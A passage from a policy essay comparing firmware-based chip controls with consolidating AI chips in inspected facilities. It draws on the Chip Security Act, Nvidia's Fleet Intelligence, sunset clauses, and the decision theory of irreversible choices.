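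In June 2026 Huizenga offered a third, narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Exporters would have to show only that a chip had not gone illegally to a country of concern, and on-site audits might be enough. The Secretary could impose additional mechanisms but would no longer have to, and not every foreign policy objective would justify them.

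| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Location verification within a year | Verification within a year that chips have not gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Purposes of later additions | Export-law compliance, preventing unauthorised use, finding smuggling middlemen, any national security or foreign policy objective | Export-law compliance, detecting diversion, finding smuggling middlemen, any national security or foreign policy objective | Export-law compliance, detecting diversion, finding smuggling middlemen, US technology leadership, orderly implementation, answering industry feedback |
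| Additions the Secretary favours | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| Remote disabling | Secretary studies ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No duty to require it, but no ban | No duty to require it, but no ban |
| Expiry date | None | None | None |

Under another part of the amendment, the Secretary could vary requirements "by geographical region and by party" in light of national security, "foreign policy objectives" and the risk of diversion. The Secretary could, for example, accept a yearly audit from a cloud company in Norway but demand continuous location checks from one in Malaysia, which would be reasonable if smuggling were more common in Malaysia. But the same wording would allow tougher checks on companies from a country that had quarrelled with the United States over trade. The Secretary could also add any country to the list of destinations of concern.

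None of the three versions bans remote disabling. The later two only avoid directing the Secretary to require it, and the June amendment leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. A Secretary who wanted to require it could try to present it as an enhancement to the existing checks. A court might read the clause as a sign that Congress had not intended this, but getting to court would be difficult because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 export-control law to these decisions. That section exempts officials from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. If Congress wanted a ban, it could write that the Secretary "may not" require remote disabling.

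The amendment has no expiry date. The Secretary would study possible enhancements two, three, four and five years after the law took effect, and would have up to two years after each study to require them. If the law took effect at the end of 2026, the last new requirements could come at the end of 2033. Congress would get a report each time, but the new requirements would not need its vote.

The Secretary could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. It would help find smugglers but, like the register that consolidation requires, it could outlast a repeal.

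The Secretary could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. A chip owner who thought officials were abusing the register would have no say in the decision.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the final version was still under negotiation in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the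 measures needed and expects the final package within days. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law.

Supporters argue that the act would enforce export controls as originally intended. The United States already limits where companies may send advanced chips, but those limits have little effect if nobody knows where the chips went. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The 2025 bills could also benefit foreign buyers, because better tracking might let the United States relax its controls and approve larger shipments.

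This argument is strong for location checks but weaker for verifying workloads, which the 2025 bills would have required the Secretary to study. Export law restricts some uses of technology, such as weapons development, but a general power to check what chips compute would go well beyond checking which country they are in.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

China reacted to the tracking proposals before Congress had adopted any of them. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had back doors. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later, Beijing denounced the plan to put the Chip Security Act and two other measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

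Nvidia answered in August 2025 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or back doors, and should not have them because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit them. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a failed American plan from the 1990s to put a government-accessible encryption chip in telephones. He did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, since these are optional and the user controls them.

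In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data-centre operators could choose to install. It tracked their chips' power use, temperature and errors and sent the readings to an Nvidia cloud service, but it could not change how the chips worked. Nvidia planned to publish the source code.

In May 2026 Nvidia made the service generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

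The compulsory tool is almost certainly the same software. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence dates from 2025, and its descriptions from December 2025 and May 2026 match closely. In both, Nvidia describes an open-source program that sends readings to a dashboard and groups chips by location into "compute zones".

Nvidia's optional software for spotting overheated chips included a location check from the start, so its later use as a tool for government audits is less clearly function creep. Wccftech reported that Nvidia had confirmed the software could show which country a chip was in. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, connected this feature to smuggling.

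The change was also public, so it does not meet Koops's requirement that function creep be imperceptible. It is closer to what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback, because Nvidia kept a purpose it had already acknowledged but stopped letting some customers choose whether to install the software. The case for calling it creep is stronger for a customer who had read only Nvidia's own posts, which presented the software as a way to keep chips running well. That customer may not have expected the data to end up in a government audit.

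The new rule is consistent with Nvidia's rejection of kill switches, because the software cannot stop a chip. But it weakens Reber's distinction between hardware back doors and optional software, since the software is no longer optional for these companies. Nvidia could stop selling to a neocloud that refused to install it, which might hurt the neocloud nearly as much as a kill switch in its chips.

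The tool currently covers more than 100,000 chips, probably at most one or two per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unmodified works on Nvidia's two newest generations but not on the older H100.

Resellers are more worried about delay than about kill switches. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American supplier with customers in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new rules "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, and feared they could end up "vilifying an entire region". But his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

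Rudometkin was also referring to a separate rule on remote access to chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November, arguing that customers could otherwise get round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia is applying the remote-access rules worldwide and wants Congress to pass legislation authorising them. Officials have thus openly extended shipment controls to cover remote use of the chips, and Congress may approve the extension afterwards.

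A sales condition is quicker to create than a law. The June amendment requires public consultation, a report to Congress and draft regulations. Nvidia only had to announce its condition, which it did three days before Huang was due to testify. Nvidia could drop the condition just as quickly, but repealing the Chip Security Act would not require Nvidia to do so, because the condition does not depend on the act.

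### Export controls on AI models

The US Commerce Department has already used export controls to take AI systems out of use without any control in a chip. On 12 June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

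People disagree about whether this was a proper use of export controls. It was easy to reverse, because the models still existed and Anthropic could make them available again. But the department kept the power, and developers now know that it is willing to use it. A company that expects the same treatment may agree to a "voluntary" request without waiting for an order.

### What happened when surveillance powers expired

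One common safeguard is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The other two provisions let investigators obtain business records and follow a suspect who kept changing phones. Congress extended them four times between December 2009 and May 2011. They lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored them the next day with new limits. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and had not been restored five years later. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before they lapsed.

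The business-records provision also gained a new use between these votes. In 2006 a secret court accepted it as a basis for collecting the phone records of huge numbers of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about the programme. By then Congress had renewed the provision several times, and some House members had voted in 2011 without seeing a classified explanation of how the agency used it.

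The expiry date did little to limit the programme while it was secret. Once people knew about the programme, the 2015 deadline gave its opponents leverage because supporters needed a new law to keep any of the power, and that law ended the bulk collection. A sunset clause for chip controls would likewise work better if officials had to publish every ruleset, and every category of licence they had refused, before each vote.

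Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a similar record. Since 2008 it has let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. It was first due to expire at the end of 2012, but Congress renewed it that year for five years, in 2018 for six years, and in 2024 for two years, until April 2026, with short extensions in between.

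When Congress renewed the surveillance law in 2024, a House amendment to make officials get a warrant before searching the collected messages for information about Americans failed on a 212–212 tie. The renewal also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help, adding many that merely have access to communications equipment. The New York Times reported that lawmakers had data centres in mind. An American facility that houses other people's AI chips might well fall under the new definition.

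Legislators could therefore have used the deadline to restrict the power, but they widened it instead. Even if they had missed the deadline, the agencies could have continued the surveillance until April 2025 under the court's latest approval. The court approves the collection for up to a year at a time.

Export controls have also stayed in force past an expiry date. The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, but President Bush declared a national emergency and continued the rules under a different law. In 2018 Congress passed a permanent export-control law, which the Chip Security Act would build on, but presidents kept renewing the emergency each year afterward.

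These are all national security powers, which legislators may be especially reluctant to give up. Britain's Coronavirus Act, by contrast, had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. By then the pandemic had become less urgent, whereas counterterrorism officials could always argue that there might be another attack. Officials could argue similarly for keeping a cap on AI training, since the absence of a catastrophe might mean that the cap is working.

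### Whether emergency powers outlast emergencies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that powers governments take in a crisis tend to outlast it. Governments expand quickly in wars and depressions and shrink afterwards, but not back to where they would otherwise have been, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet. The agencies and businesses that gained from the new powers defend them. People also get used to the government doing more, and become more willing to accept it in the next crisis.

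One of Higgs's examples also shows a power changing its purpose. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control trade with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, with the country at peace, President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the United States during a financial panic. The act was still law after the war, so he could do this without first asking Congress, which approved it three days later.

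In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that people who make ratchet arguments about civil liberties rarely explain why powers should be easy to expand but hard to reduce. American governments have often given up wartime powers. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 within three years, for example, and Americans had much stronger free-speech rights in 1970 than before the First World War. Where a power does last, Posner and Vermeule add, people may have learned from the crisis that it was useful all along.

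The two sides partly discuss different things. Higgs wrote mostly about economic controls and the size of government, while Posner and Vermeule wrote about wartime limits on civil liberties. It is also hard to tell how much of the growth in government came from crises, since governments grew during the 20th century in countries with very different histories. Neither book shows that emergency powers always last or usually fade.

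Chip controls would provide part of the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule found missing. Once the hardware and firmware for licensing are in the chips, a government that ends licensing can restore it for much less than it first cost. A licensing system would also create people whose jobs depend on it. Nvidia's November announcement alone included a new chief compliance officer and a vice president to lead a new national security team.

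Chips wear out, and a manufacturer can leave a control out of the next generation. The United States left the ability to degrade civilian signals out of its newer GPS satellites, although this took far longer than switching the degradation off. A control that depends on hardware will therefore weaken over time if governments stop renewing the hardware.

In their later book *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argued that laws do little to restrain American presidents, but that elections and public opinion do much more. The history of the National Emergencies Act supports the first claim. It suggests that a yearly deadline achieves little when the person who holds the power can extend it alone. Under the 1976 act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran,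 and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades.

American elections protect chip owners abroad less than those in the United States. A cloud company in Malaysia has no vote in them, and the Chip Security Act's requirements would apply to exports rather than to chips in the United States, so American voters might never notice if officials misused those requirements.

### Laws, treaties and firmware expire differently

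Suppose a country joins a chip treaty, passes a law against training runs above the treaty's cap, and fits its chips with a ruleset that enforces the cap. Its treaty membership, the law and the ruleset could each end on a different date and with different results.

| What ends | What changes | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The national law, through a sunset clause | Officials can no longer use the powers it gave them, except in cases it exempts | The treaty obligation, the ruleset in the chips, and records officials have collected |
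| The country's treaty membership, after it gives notice | The country no longer owes other members compliance or inspections | The national law and the ruleset in the chips |
| The ruleset, at an expiry date in firmware | The chips follow their default, which may be to stop, run a baseline or run freely | The law against large training runs, the treaty, and the power to sign a new ruleset |

If the law expires first, a company may legally start a larger training run, but its chips will still block it. The company could ask a court to order the signers to repeal the ruleset, but this would help only if enough of them were within the court's jurisdiction. If the ruleset expires first and leaves the chips unrestricted, the company could start the run but might face prosecution.

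The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before withdrawing and to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. A state that controls its own equipment can ignore a notice period if it is willing to accept the consequences.

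A treaty is harder for a state to leave if it needs other governments' signatures to lift the limits on its chips. Suppose five governments share control of a ruleset, four must sign any repeal, and one withdraws from the treaty after three months' notice. Withdrawal ends that government's treaty obligations, but its companies' chips will still enforce the cap because it has only one of the four signatures it needs. If the chips also depend on 90-day licences from the other members, those members could stop the chips about three months after the withdrawal by refusing to renew the licences.

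The members could agree in advance to release a departing country's chips when its notice period ends. That would make the right to withdraw effective, but it would also give any member a legal way to obtain unrestricted chips. Governments that fear a breakout would probably want a much longer notice period in exchange.

A country can also keep treaty rules after leaving the treaty. Before Britain left the European Union in 2020, its parliament passed a law that kept most EU rules in force as domestic law, so that businesses would not face a sudden gap in regulation. A country leaving a chip treaty might likewise keep its domestic rules on consolidation. Foreign inspections would end, but a university would still have to keep its chips in a declared facility until the legislature changed the law.

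A legislature could keep chip restrictions from outlasting the law behind them by forbidding its government to sign any ruleset or licence that runs past the law's expiry. The signers would then need a law in force each time they extended the restriction. But legislatures often miss deadlines. Congress restored the PATRIOT Act provisions a day late in 2015, and the Senate passed the 2024 renewal of Section 702 shortly after midnight on the day it was due to lapse. Investigators can tolerate a gap of a few hours, but if chips stopped by default when their ruleset expired, the same delay could shut down every data centre that used them. A legislature that ties firmware to a law's expiry date would therefore need either a default that keeps ordinary work running or a vote held months before the deadline.

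## The two approaches compared in four cases of abuse

An expiry date can end a control that nobody defends, but a government that is abusing a control will usually want to keep it. How long the abuse lasts then depends on who else can stop it, which varies with the kind of abuse. The four cases below compare the two approaches under the same events.

In the firmware version, owners keep their chips in FlexHEG enclosures, and five governments hold the signing keys. Except where noted, the governments use Aarne and Petrie's starting configuration, in which all five must sign a new ruleset and a majority can extend the current one. In the consolidated version, ordinary chips are kept in declared buildings in their owners' country. A contractor runs each building for the government, and foreign inspectors monitor it.

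### All the controllers want to end an emergency rule

Suppose an AI accident leads the governments to stop all training runs above 10²² operations. A year later they all want to drop the rule.

With firmware, the repeal might take days if the rule is a setting that signers can switch off, or weeks if engineers have to remove code and test a new release. With consolidation, the United States and China can amend the treaty in one meeting. The chips don't have to change, so larger runs can start once each country has repealed its own law and inspectors allow them. A university that wants its machines back on campus might have to wait more than a year for a power supply, but it can use them in the monitored building until then.

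Both approaches allow restrictions to be lifted quickly once everyone agrees, but reaching agreement could take far longer. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their treaty's restrictions, including a consensus on which alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. They add that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. These concerns are reasonable, but a government that wanted to keep the rule could always point to one that was still unresolved. A rule adopted after an accident could then stay in force because of unemployment, which would be close to function creep.

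### A government turns the system on its opponents

Suppose a government wants to stop a university's 200 chips because its researchers have embarrassed a minister.

If the chips need licences from their home government, it can refuse to renew them, perhaps on the pretext that they have gone missing.

If the design has a shared ruleset but no licences for individual chips, the government cannot single out the university through the firmware. It would have to send the police or threaten the university's funding.

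With consolidation, the government tells the contractor to close the university's accounts, which takes minutes. With licensing, the university might have up to 90 days before its last licence ran out. Either way, only the country's own courts, legislature or next government can stop this. They might need months or years to act, but the university could then be working again within a day, unless someone had sold or destroyed its chips.

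### A foreign government disables another country's chips

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, one foreign signer cannot stop another country's chips, because a majority can extend the ruleset without that signer. But they also discuss giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. They don't expect states to use this veto regularly, but it would give countries that were falling behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. One country could therefore join the agreement to gain the power to impose a shutdown that another considers abuse.

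A foreign government might also gain this power through the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each build their own supervising processor for every device, and the device would lock down if the two processors' outputs differed. This would stop either bloc from secretly loosening the rules. But a bloc that hid a fault in its processor could presumably use it to make the outputs differ and stop the other bloc's chips.

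The country whose chips were disabled has no quick technical remedy. It can negotiate, try to break into the enclosures, or replace the chips, which could take years.

Consolidating chips within a country's own borders protects it much better. Foreign inspectors can report what they see, but they can't switch the chips off unless the treaty's council has had an off switch retrofitted. A hostile state would have to use sanctions, sabotage or force to shut the chips down. A small country that saved money by keeping its chips in a neighbour's facility would lose this protection, because the neighbour could unplug them and the owners' courts could not intervene.

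### A majority of signers adds a content restriction

For this case, suppose three of the five signatures are enough to change the ruleset. Three governments sign an update that blocks every AI model not on a list they have approved. The other two governments object, but chips in their countries must install the update within about three months or stop working.

A repeal also needs three signatures, so one of the three supporters has to change its mind, perhaps after an election. Owners who want the repeal can then get it within a day. If the rules had required all five signatures, the two objectors could have blocked the restriction.

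With consolidation, the three governments can order the contractors in their own countries to block unapproved models, while the other two change nothing at their facilities. Users in the three countries might still be able to rent chips in the other two. The restriction therefore affects fewer people, but any government can impose it at home without the others' votes.

| Case | Approach | Who can end it | Time needed | What remains |
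|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants to end an emergency rule | Firmware | All five signers | Days or weeks | Enclosures, keys and the means to bring the rule back |
| | Consolidation | The United States and China, then national legislatures | A day for the treaty, longer for national laws, over a year to rehouse some chips | Buildings, chip registers and job records |
| A government targets opponents | Firmware with home-government licences | The country's courts, legislature or next government | Months or years to decide, a day to deliver a licence | The power to refuse the next licence |
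| | Consolidation | The same | Months or years to decide, minutes to restore an account | The contractor's control of access and its records |
| A foreign state disables chips | Firmware with foreign licences | The foreign state | As long as the dispute lasts, or years to replace the chips | The same power over every remaining chip |
| | Consolidation at home | No remote shutdown to end | None, unless the foreign state damages the site | The site's known location |
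| A majority restricts content | Firmware, three of five signatures | Any three signers | Until one supporter changes its mind, then a day | Code for checking models against a list |
| | Consolidation | Each government, for its own sites | Varies by country, then hours | The contractors' filters and records |

### A simple model of expected harm

An arrangement that makes abuse more likely could still do less harm if the abuse ends sooner. A simple formula captures this trade-off:

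expected harm = probability of abuse × harm per month × months until it ends.

The months until it ends are the time people need to notice the abuse, agree to end it and carry out the repeal.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose abuse does one unit of harm a month under either approach. Firmware controls have a 20 per cent chance of abuse, which lasts three months, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 units. Consolidation has a 2 per cent chance of abuse, which lasts 30 months, so its expected harm is also 0.6 units. The two are equal because firmware abuse is ten times as likely but lasts a tenth as long. If it were less than ten times as likely, firmware controls would have the lower expected harm.

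This break-even ratio depends heavily on how the months are split between stages. Suppose people need one month to notice the abuse and one month to agree on repeal under either approach. Carrying out the repeal then takes one month with firmware and 28 with consolidation, because owners have to find new buildings. If agreement takes longer, both totals grow by the same number of months, and the difference in execution time affects the ratio less.

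| Months to agree | Firmware, total months | Consolidation, total months | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 14 | 41 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 26 | 53 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 62 | 89 | 1.4 |

With two years of argument, firmware becomes the more harmful approach if its abuse is more than about twice as likely as abuse of consolidation. If firmware abuse were still ten times as likely, its expected harm would be 5.2, compared with 1.06 for consolidation.

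The 28-month figure also depends on the abuse ending only when the chips move out. That is true if the building's operator can't be trusted at all. But if a court can order the operator to reopen an account, carrying out the repeal takes almost no time. With one month to notice the abuse and one to agree on the repeal, the abuse then lasts two months under consolidation and three with firmware, so firmware would do less harm only if its abuse were less than two-thirds as likely.

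The time to agree may also differ. If five governments need 24 months to agree on a firmware repeal and one country's court needs six to restore access to a building, the totals are 26 months and seven months. Firmware abuse would then have to be about a quarter as likely for the two approaches to be equal. Restoring access could instead take longer than agreeing on a repeal, for example if the signers were democracies and the building's host country had no independent courts.

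Firmware abuse is also not necessarily more likely. In the earlier example of captured signers, the chance of an abusive rule was 20 per cent with a single signer but 0.7 per cent if four of five had to sign. These two firmware designs differ about thirtyfold, which is more than the tenfold difference between firmware and consolidation in the example.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats the abuse as a single episode, but whoever regains power may bring a restriction back. If a restriction returns after a fraction r of repeals, the expected number of episodes is 1/(1 − r). Suppose it returns after half of firmware repeals, because the enclosures are still in place, but after a tenth of consolidation repeals, because those repeals disperse the chips. The expected number of episodes is then 2 for firmware and 1.1 for consolidation, and the expected harms in the first example become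 1.2 and 0.67. If the consolidated chips stay where they are, the contractor can close the accounts again as easily as before, and consolidation loses this advantage.

Repeated abuse can also do more harm than its total length suggests. A newspaper might survive one three-month shutdown but not three of them. Some harms continue after the restriction ends, as when officials use a facility's records to identify and imprison a source. Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from others and can't be measured on the same scale as money. Someone's imprisonment and a month of lost research can't be measured on one scale either, so a single figure for harm per month hides large differences between harms.

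Some abuses are also much easier to notice than others. A university knows immediately when its chips stop, but people might use a model for a year before discovering that a filter removes certain answers. If people took 12 months to notice the firmware abuse in the first example, instead of one, it would last 14 months and its expected harm would rise from 0.6 to 2.8. A filter on a consolidated facility's servers could be just as hard to detect.

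The comparison's largest omission is the harm from ending a control too early. If a dangerous training run would cause 100 units of harm, an approach that leaves a 1 per cent chance of one adds 1 unit of expected harm, and an approach that leaves a 0.2 per cent chance adds 0.2. That difference of 0.8 units could easily outweigh the difference in expected harm from abuse.

It is not obvious which approach deserves the higher figure. Signers can lift a firmware rule quickly, but no state can lift a shared rule alone. A state that expels inspectors from a consolidated site can run anything on the chips there. Aarne and Petrie identify a similar weakness in agreements that only verify what states do. If such an agreement collapses, its members can immediately use large amounts of unrestricted computing for whatever they had given up. They add that this danger could make states more reluctant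 to cause a collapse.

### Collingridge on technologies that are hard to correct

The model needs estimates of how likely and how harmful abuse is, and nobody has good ones. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, thought people usually face this problem with new technologies. They can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". His advice was to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of an easily corrected decision as one where, if it is wrong, people can find out quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply.

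According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge also identified four signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied these to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, among other cases. Large units can be cheap to run if the original decision was right, but they make a wrong decision slow and expensive to correct.

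A new building for consolidated chips has all four signs. It needs transformers that take more than a year to arrive, and it is hard to use for anything else. This supports the common view that consolidation is harder to reverse. But most chips would stay in existing large data centres, where inspection adds only staff and equipment, which governments can remove fairly quickly.

Firmware controls also depend on hardware that is slow and expensive to put in place. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would have to oversee the production of FlexHEG devices and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Each major bloc might station someone at every facility involved. The factory's machines might need the body's authorisation to make any other design. Inspectors would also thoroughly test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were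 compromised, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie hope that a mature system would let most chips go untracked, but its inspectors and registers could easily outlast a particular ruleset.

Unit size also doesn't clearly favor either approach. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones because they leave more options open. Chips in their owners' own machine rooms look like many small units, but if one ruleset governs them all, a mistake in it affects every chip. Consolidated facilities are physically large, but their operators could follow different rules, and an owner could leave a bad facility if others had space. Collingridge's signs therefore distinguish hardware from rules better than they distinguish consolidation from firmware.

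Collingridge's views on decision-making are similarly hard to apply. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". A veto can stop a dubious project before anyone builds it, but it also lets one signer preserve a mistaken restriction. Collingridge also warned that experts attached to an established technology tend to shield it from criticism. Both a council of signers and an inspectorate would employ people whose jobs depended on the controls, and governments would probably ask those people whether the controls were working.

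Croy's main objection is that making a technology easy to correct costs money and may not be worth it. The value of easy correction depends on how often mistakes happen and how serious they are, which Collingridge thought nobody could predict for a new technology. Croy argues that people can often make rough predictions, and that when they know very little, they should develop several options and make sure some are easy to correct. For chip controls, this would favour small trials of both approaches over an early commitment to either.

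### Arrow and Fisher on irreversible choices

Economists have a more formal argument for keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefit of an activity and so justify restricting it. Sunstein explains their example of a redwood forest that its owners could preserve or cut down. If they preserve it now, they can still cut it down later, after learning more about its value. Cutting it down now removes that option, so the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to account for the loss.

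The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for this extra cost: the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and people can learn more by waiting. The argument doesn't assume that anyone dislikes risk, since Arrow and Fisher derived it for a decision-maker who cares only about average results (Graham-Tomasi, *Quasi-Option Value*, 1993).

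The same reasoning applies to chip controls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restriction on training has a 50 per cent chance of being necessary, and that governments will find out after a year. Keeping it for a second year brings a net benefit of 10 units if it is necessary and a net loss of 8 if it is not.

- A permanent restriction has an expected value in the second year of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.
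- If governments can drop the restriction as soon as they learn that it is unnecessary, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- If dropping it takes six months, they suffer half the loss first, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

Being able to drop the restriction immediately is worth 4 units, so governments should be willing to pay up to 4 units more for a control that allows it. A six-month delay halves this advantage, whether the delay comes from moving chips or from disputes over signatures.

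For firmware, the penalty for irreversibility applies most clearly to parts that nobody can remove from a finished chip, such as a FlexHEG enclosure or the circuits of an embedded off-switch. For consolidation, it applies to destroyed chips, money already spent on buildings, and records that officials have copied. Neither approach is as irreversible as cutting down an ancient forest, since owners eventually replace chips and can find other buildings. The OECD notes that irreversibility comes in many degrees, so the argument supports placing some value on flexibility in both approaches but doesn't establish which deserves the larger penalty.

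Graham-Tomasi describes a direct way to compare flexibility, from the economists Jones and Ostroy. One position is more flexible than another if, at any given cost, it allows every move the other allows and possibly more. By this definition, neither approach is more flexible than the other. Firmware controls let governments cheaply replace one worldwide cap with another, which they could not do as precisely with inspectors. If the chips are consolidated instead, governments can withdraw the inspectors and leave the chips with no built-in controls, whereas FlexHEG devices would have to be replaced to get the same result.

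Arrow and Fisher's result is also less helpful when both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Sunstein makes this point about climate change, where cutting emissions involves costs that nobody can recover, while not cutting them may do permanent damage. For AI, Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, controls on training would no longer be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls on how people use AI. Delay would also let AI hardware spread further and become harder to track.

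Environmental economists disagree about which kind of irreversibility usually matters more. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, write that the effect of unrecoverable costs, which favours waiting, is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage. In another abstract for the same work, Sims adds political inflexibility to those costs, a problem that both kinds of chip control could have. But *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* reports that the danger of irreversible warming outweighed the danger of unrecoverable investment in most of the climate policy cases it examined.

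The condition that people can learn by waiting may not hold for chip controls either. If a cap prevents every training run that might be dangerous, governments may get little evidence about whether those runs would have been dangerous. Research on smaller models could still help, but Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict some of it. Governments could then spend years under a control they were technically able to remove, without learning enough to decide whether they should.
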